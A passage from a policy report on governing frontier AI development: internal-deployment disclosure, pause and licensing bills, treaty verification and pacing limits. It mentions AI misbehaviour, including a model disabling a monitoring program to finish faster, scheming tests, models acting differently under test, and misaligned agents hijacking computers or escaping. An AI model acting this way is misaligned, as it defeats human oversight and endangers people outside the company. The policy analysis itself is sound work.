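| New York's RAISE Act | The same in more detail, and register beforehand | State officials by about 1 May, unless they have agreed to a longer schedule |
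| EU AI Act, if it covers the model | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risk, and send a model report | The Commission, within two weeks of the company knowing that training will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| EU AI Act, if it does not | Nothing specific to this model | Perhaps never |
| Voluntary federal testing | Nothing, because the tests precede a release | Never, unless the company offers the model |
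| White House Accord | Monitor the model and have the controls audited | The company's auditor, at no fixed time |

The dates for the two states are optimistic because they assume that the company assessed the model promptly and clearly identified it in its summary. Neither statute requires either of these. If reports were yearly, California might not hear of the model until six months after the company had retired it. The public might never hear of it. New York's first annual report, due from January 2028, may include anything its office considers relevant to safety, but it can't reveal trade secrets.

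An accident would not necessarily lead to earlier disclosure. If the model switched off a monitoring program in March to finish a job sooner, and nobody was hurt, the company would have to report it only if the incident fell under the state laws' narrow clause on models that deceive their developers. The company would be the first to decide whether the clause applied.

The model might have finished its most important work before anyone outside the company could react. The company would release the model's successor with a transparency report and a full set of tests, but those tests of the new model would not necessarily show what the old one had contributed to it.

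### Proposals for disclosure and earlier testing

The mildest proposals would make companies disclose more about the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, groups the information they could disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company might report, for example, what its best internal model can do, which teams rely on it, who monitors it and who may switch it off. The paper weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure in each category. It suggests that companies could use the framework for both public documents and the private reports that California, New York and the European code require. The framework would help officials now, because the state laws require summaries but don't fully specify what they should contain.

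In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint published in August, explains how such a rule could work, drawing on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file confidentially every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research AI does.

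In the example, if the researchers handed most of their experiments to the model on Monday 1 February, the company would have to tell the government by Friday 5 February, but California might not find out until May.

ARI prefers measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. Companies could add their own estimates of how many researchers' hours the AI replaces, but only as a supplement. They would also have to show that human oversight was meaningful, which means that reviewers had enough time and information to judge the AI's work and could stop it before it entered the research process. A company would fail this test if a few engineers approved thousands of changes an hour.

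Disclosure alone does not stop development or internal use, so the blueprint would also apply the same safety standards to internal and external use, and government examiners would check compliance. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or internal use for 72 hours. If they asked a court for an extension within that time, the halt would continue while the court decided. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. No American law in force gives officials this power over internal work.

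The blueprint's compute threshold is a weakness. The blueprint covers developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. ARI acknowledges that the threshold will become less effective and wants the regulator to adjust it. The reports on automated research should be less affected, because they concern what a covered company's research as a whole depends on.

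Stix and colleagues would put the main check earlier, before a company lets its staff use a model. They recommend testing every highly advanced model for scheming at that point and choosing controls based on the results. Staff would get access according to need, one internal team would monitor use, and a separate board would oversee important decisions. The company would describe the model to selected officials before internal use began, and would plan with the government for emergencies.

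Parts of this already happen voluntarily. For example, OpenAI ran alignment tests before employees could use versions of Astra. But the company itself decides whether a model has passed.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep this information private. A rival that learned how a leading developer divides work between people and AI could copy the method, and might speed up the race the disclosure was meant to make safer. Anthropic gave this reason for removing evidence from METR's published assessment. Confidential filing reduces the problem, but the public then has to trust officials who may lack the expertise to question what they read. ARI's compromise is to publish summaries of only the section on safety, evaluation and oversight, which is less commercially sensitive.

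A government office that collected details of the strongest unreleased models would attract spies. This is a good reason not to gather model weights or full technical plans in one place, but it is a weaker objection to inspectors who read documents on the company's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work at the plants they oversee. The models are already targets for spies. Kwon and Casper describe strong protection, such as networks cut off from the internet and close monitoring of staff, as expensive and slow, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skimp on it.

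How much a rule slows research depends heavily on how it defines internal use. If a company had to test every experimental version for two weeks and built a new one every month, testing would take up nearly half the time. Staff could keep using the previous version, but research would slow down, including some safety research. A rule could instead apply once a model does work that the company relies on or gains access to sensitive systems. Kwon and Casper think this would be well targeted but hard for regulators to verify. Their alternative is to apply the rule once a company has used a set amount of computation to run a model. That would be easier to check, though it might cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

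A company has a strong reason to watch its own models, because a model that sabotaged its research would harm the company first. That motive did not prevent the failures of 2026. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company also doesn't suffer all the harm from a mistake, since a model that escapes can hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

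Other industries have accepted supervision before a product is released. Drug companies in the United States must submit their plans for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration before the trials begin, and the agency keeps their trade secrets confidential. This shows that regulators can examine unreleased work without handing it to competitors. Stix and colleagues found similar rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, including limits on who may handle them inside an organisation. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a chemical, can change from week to week and help design its replacement.

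### What outsiders can see for themselves

Some signs of a company's internal work are hard to hide. Satellite photographs show data centres and their cooling equipment, while building permits and grid connections show roughly how much electricity a site can use. Chip makers and cloud providers know what they have sold. Listed companies such as Anthropic publish their spending, and job advertisements suggest whom a company is hiring.

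These signs set an upper limit on what a company could be doing. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as an Nvidia H100 does in training, together they could complete 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 40 days. An outsider could therefore work out that the company was able to train a model above the threshold about every six weeks. But the same electricity could have been used to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments.

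Staffing and spending figures are just as ambiguous. If a company's models kept improving while it stopped hiring researchers, AI might be doing more of the research, but the company might also have bought more chips or found a better method. Published accounts do not normally show how much computing power people direct and how much AI agents direct. An outsider who combined all these signs might notice that something had changed, but would still need the company's records to find out what.

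People outside the company cannot learn from chips or accounts which unreleased models exist, what they can do, or which systems they are allowed to change. They also cannot count how often a model ignored an instruction and an employee stopped it in time. Transluce's method of following traces on public websites would not work for an agent that stayed on the company's own network.

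## Proposals to halt, slow or license development

No federal law lets an American official stop a company from training a more capable model. In September 2026, members of Congress announced two bills that would change this. One would ban superintelligence, and the other would license frontier models and ban AI that improves itself. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development across the industry. All of these proposals depend on outsiders knowing what a company is building, which they mostly can't find out today.

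### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and on governments to impose the pause if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

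Some people who now want to slow down think the letter came too early. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Amodei compares studying their alignment to learning psychology from bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but governments could have used six months to train inspectors and work out how to check what a data centre is doing, since neither task required a more capable model.

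In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Unlike the earlier letter, which set a length of time, the statement set conditions for ending the ban, but it did not specify who would decide when they were met.

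Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), says the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

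These penalties would deter a company, but the bill's definition of superintelligence is far too broad. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual definition of AGI. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, so a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in 2026 qualify, and the new agency would then have to supervise their destruction.

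### A treaty and how to verify it

If the United States alone banned superintelligence, developers elsewhere could continue working on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have therefore drafted an international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, but leave existing safe applications available. Owners would have to register any computing cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

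Verification would start with the chips, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They would then monitor the declared sites for forbidden training runs. Spies and whistleblowers might reveal undeclared sites.

This works well as long as a dangerous model needs a large data centre. At the rate used earlier for an H100, 16 chips would take about 500 years to complete 10^26 operations. If training became six times as efficient each year, then after four years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under five months. With a threefold gain each year, they would still need about six years. Inspectors would therefore have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for a few machines in an ordinary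 office.

MIRI's draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient or otherwise more dangerous. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips and take the results abroad from memory. To enforce it strictly, a government would have to monitor scientists as well as data centres.

The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, using lessons from arms control. It would also give an international body authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries outside a coalition of democracies might trust such a body more. But the General Assembly can't bind its members, so the United States and China would still have to agree to let inspectors in.

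A slowdown is harder to verify than a halt, because a company that keeps its chips running could be serving customers or building a more capable model. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including the time it took, the user and the model. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish what share of its computing power went to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

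Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing power, a company allowed to use 20 per cent for more capable models could secretly use 26 per cent.

Even an honest cut in research computation would slow progress by proportionally less than the cut itself. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on research computation to the power of 0.45. Cutting the share of computation used for research from 66 to 20 per cent, with the same research labour, would reduce the speed of progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 per cent, of what it was.

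### Which uses of a coding agent would count?

Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that it would also stop models from independently changing their core objectives or shutdown controls. Changes to a shutdown control are fairly easy to define, but self-improvement is much harder to define because developers already use AI to write most of their code.

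Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes a limited improvement from one that improves the process that produces further improvements. Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. The answer depends on how the law is worded:

| What the agent does | Ban on any AI contribution | Ban on AI work that no person approves | Ban on improving the process itself |
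|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a bug that an engineer found in the training code | Banned | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Makes the training code twice as fast, with an engineer's approval | Banned | Allowed | Unclear, because later models would benefit too |
| Designs and runs experiments, then gives an engineer the best results | Banned | Depends on what counts as approval | Probably banned |
| Chooses the next model's training method and starts the run | Banned | Banned | Banned |

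A ban on any contribution would outlaw most current work at the leading laboratories, including bug fixes that make training safer. If the law required only a person's approval, a company could employ someone to approve everything. A ban on improving the process would target the actual danger most closely, but an official would have to predict which of thousands of small changes would speed up later research.

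A waiting period avoids some of these problems. If a company had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, as Amodei wants, an auditor would mainly need to know when the model was ready and when that work began. If each new model takes 120 days to build with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle to up to 210 days and reduce the number of new models from three a year to fewer than two. The effect would be smaller if staff kept working with the older model in the meantime.

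Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. Other proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for its own research. Lorica doubts that this would help, because customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's training systems and may never see the risks of that access.

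### Licences and what a regulator cannot yet measure

Khanna's bill would also create an agency to license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. The bill would reach further into a company than any American law in force, because the company would need permission before training a model.

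An American drug company must show a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective for a particular condition before selling it. A frontier model has no single purpose, so a regulator licensing one would have to choose which of its many uses to test. If companies needed the licence before training, there would be no finished model to test, and officials would have to judge the company's plans, its security and how its previous models behaved.

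Nuclear power is a better guide to judging the risk of rare disasters. American regulators aim to keep serious damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate the risk by working out which combinations of failures would cause an accident, then using the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. This method doesn't yet work for language models, because no one can break one down into parts with known failure rates.

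Testing the whole model is possible but demanding. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a tester must run about 30,000 tasks without seeing a dangerous action. The result also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, which testers can't assume because models often suspect they are being tested. If a company ran a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 dangerous actions a day. Each substantial update to the model would require new tests.

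A regulator would also need to know how capable a model is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no true scale on which each unit represents the same increase. A regulator can still set a pass mark on a particular test, but it can't easily write a licence condition such as "no more than 10 per cent more capable than the last model", because the percentage would depend on which test it chose.

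The amount of research that AI does for itself is equally hard to measure. METR saw private data at Anthropic, but says that much of the evidence the company later removed from its report had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three. Such figures would be useful to a licensing agency, which would still have to decide what levels to allow.

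### What company leaders ask for

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a federal licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Dario Amodei favoured milder measures for longer, but in a June 2026 essay he wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". The essay, summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), called for a system like the one for aircraft. Outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block an unsafe release.

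By September Amodei was also asking the industry to slow down, because AI was accelerating AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment.

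Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei added an outline for American legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

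In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not protect companies from lawsuits. He is less convinced by Anthropic's strategy of leading the market in order to raise everyone's safety standards. He thinks that a leading company encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

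OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more specific limit, based on how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity and promise not to go below it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated goal. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one.

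OpenAI's figures show why Pachocki thinks this is urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 of the company's models. Their pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on loss would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

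*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would save up improvements during the slowdown and advance very quickly once it ended, or that someone would steal the improvements. They still support the limit if an independent party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and companies could add further limits later.

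### Whether the leading companies would gain

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. If a licence cost $50 million a year in tests and paperwork, a company earning $68 billion would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one earning $200 million would spend a quarter. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. His September essay won't reassure them, because in it he promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

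The suspicion of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. A costly licence protects companies that already have one, unless the law exempts small developers. A common limit on AI ability instead helps the leader's rivals, which can catch up while the leader has to stop at the limit. Anthropic also loses some secrecy by having embedded evaluators. A company can benefit from a good rule, so lawmakers should judge a rule by whom it would burden and whether it would reduce the danger, whatever the company's motives.

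### Competition with China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it. In September, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports this remark and the warning by Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

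How long the United States could safely pause depends on its lead. Its lead in chips is large, but UK AISI found that the best open models, many of them Chinese, match the hacking abilities of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a pause of that length could use up the whole lead in this area. But American security agencies accuse them of extracting abilities from American models. If that is true, which China's Commerce Ministry denies, Chinese progress would slow when American companies stopped releasing better models to copy.

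China already requires a form of approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules are largely about political content. They exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so they leave the same gap over internal use as the rules in the American states and possibly the EU.

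China's government has mostly called for cooperation on advanced AI and opposed limits aimed at itself. The head of its Ministry of State Security has urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. But when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and continued chip controls in an essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that the Commerce Ministry called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, according to the same article.

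Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The agreement does not limit which AI systems either country may train. The channel could still be a useful start, because governments that share information about incidents may learn how far they can trust each other's reports.

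Chip controls make a stricter agreement harder to reach. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. American negotiators could offer chips in return for inspections, but this would shrink the lead that lets the United States slow down without falling behind.

### Lost benefits, state power and doubts about the danger

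Slowing AI would also delay any benefits it brings. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A 0.37 per cent chance of human extinction would cause the same expected number of deaths, given a world population of 8.2 billion. By this measure alone, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points.

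This calculation is crude, since it ignores future generations and assumes that cures would reach everyone immediately. It also assumes that a pause would delay all of AI's benefits, although most proposals would let people keep using existing models, which can do useful medical research. But it shows how much the case for a pause depends on the estimated risk of extinction. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should support a pause that would remove only a small part of it, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject a pause even if it would remove all of it.

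The power to halt or license AI could itself be dangerous. An agency that decides who may train a model could favour the government's friends or punish a company whose model produces criticism of the president. If a treaty exempted military work, governments might end up with the only advanced AI. The Decoder describes a tension in Amodei's June essay between the state as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny. Court review and published licensing criteria would reduce the danger in a democracy but would do little in a country without independent courts.

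Some critics doubt that the danger justifies halting, slowing or licensing development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because institutions take time to adopt it. They prefer to strengthen society's defences and think that restricting AI to a few licensed developers would make society more fragile. The break-ins of 2026 did little known damage, but they weaken the case for relying on gradual adoption, because the agents attacked other organisations during their developers' tests.
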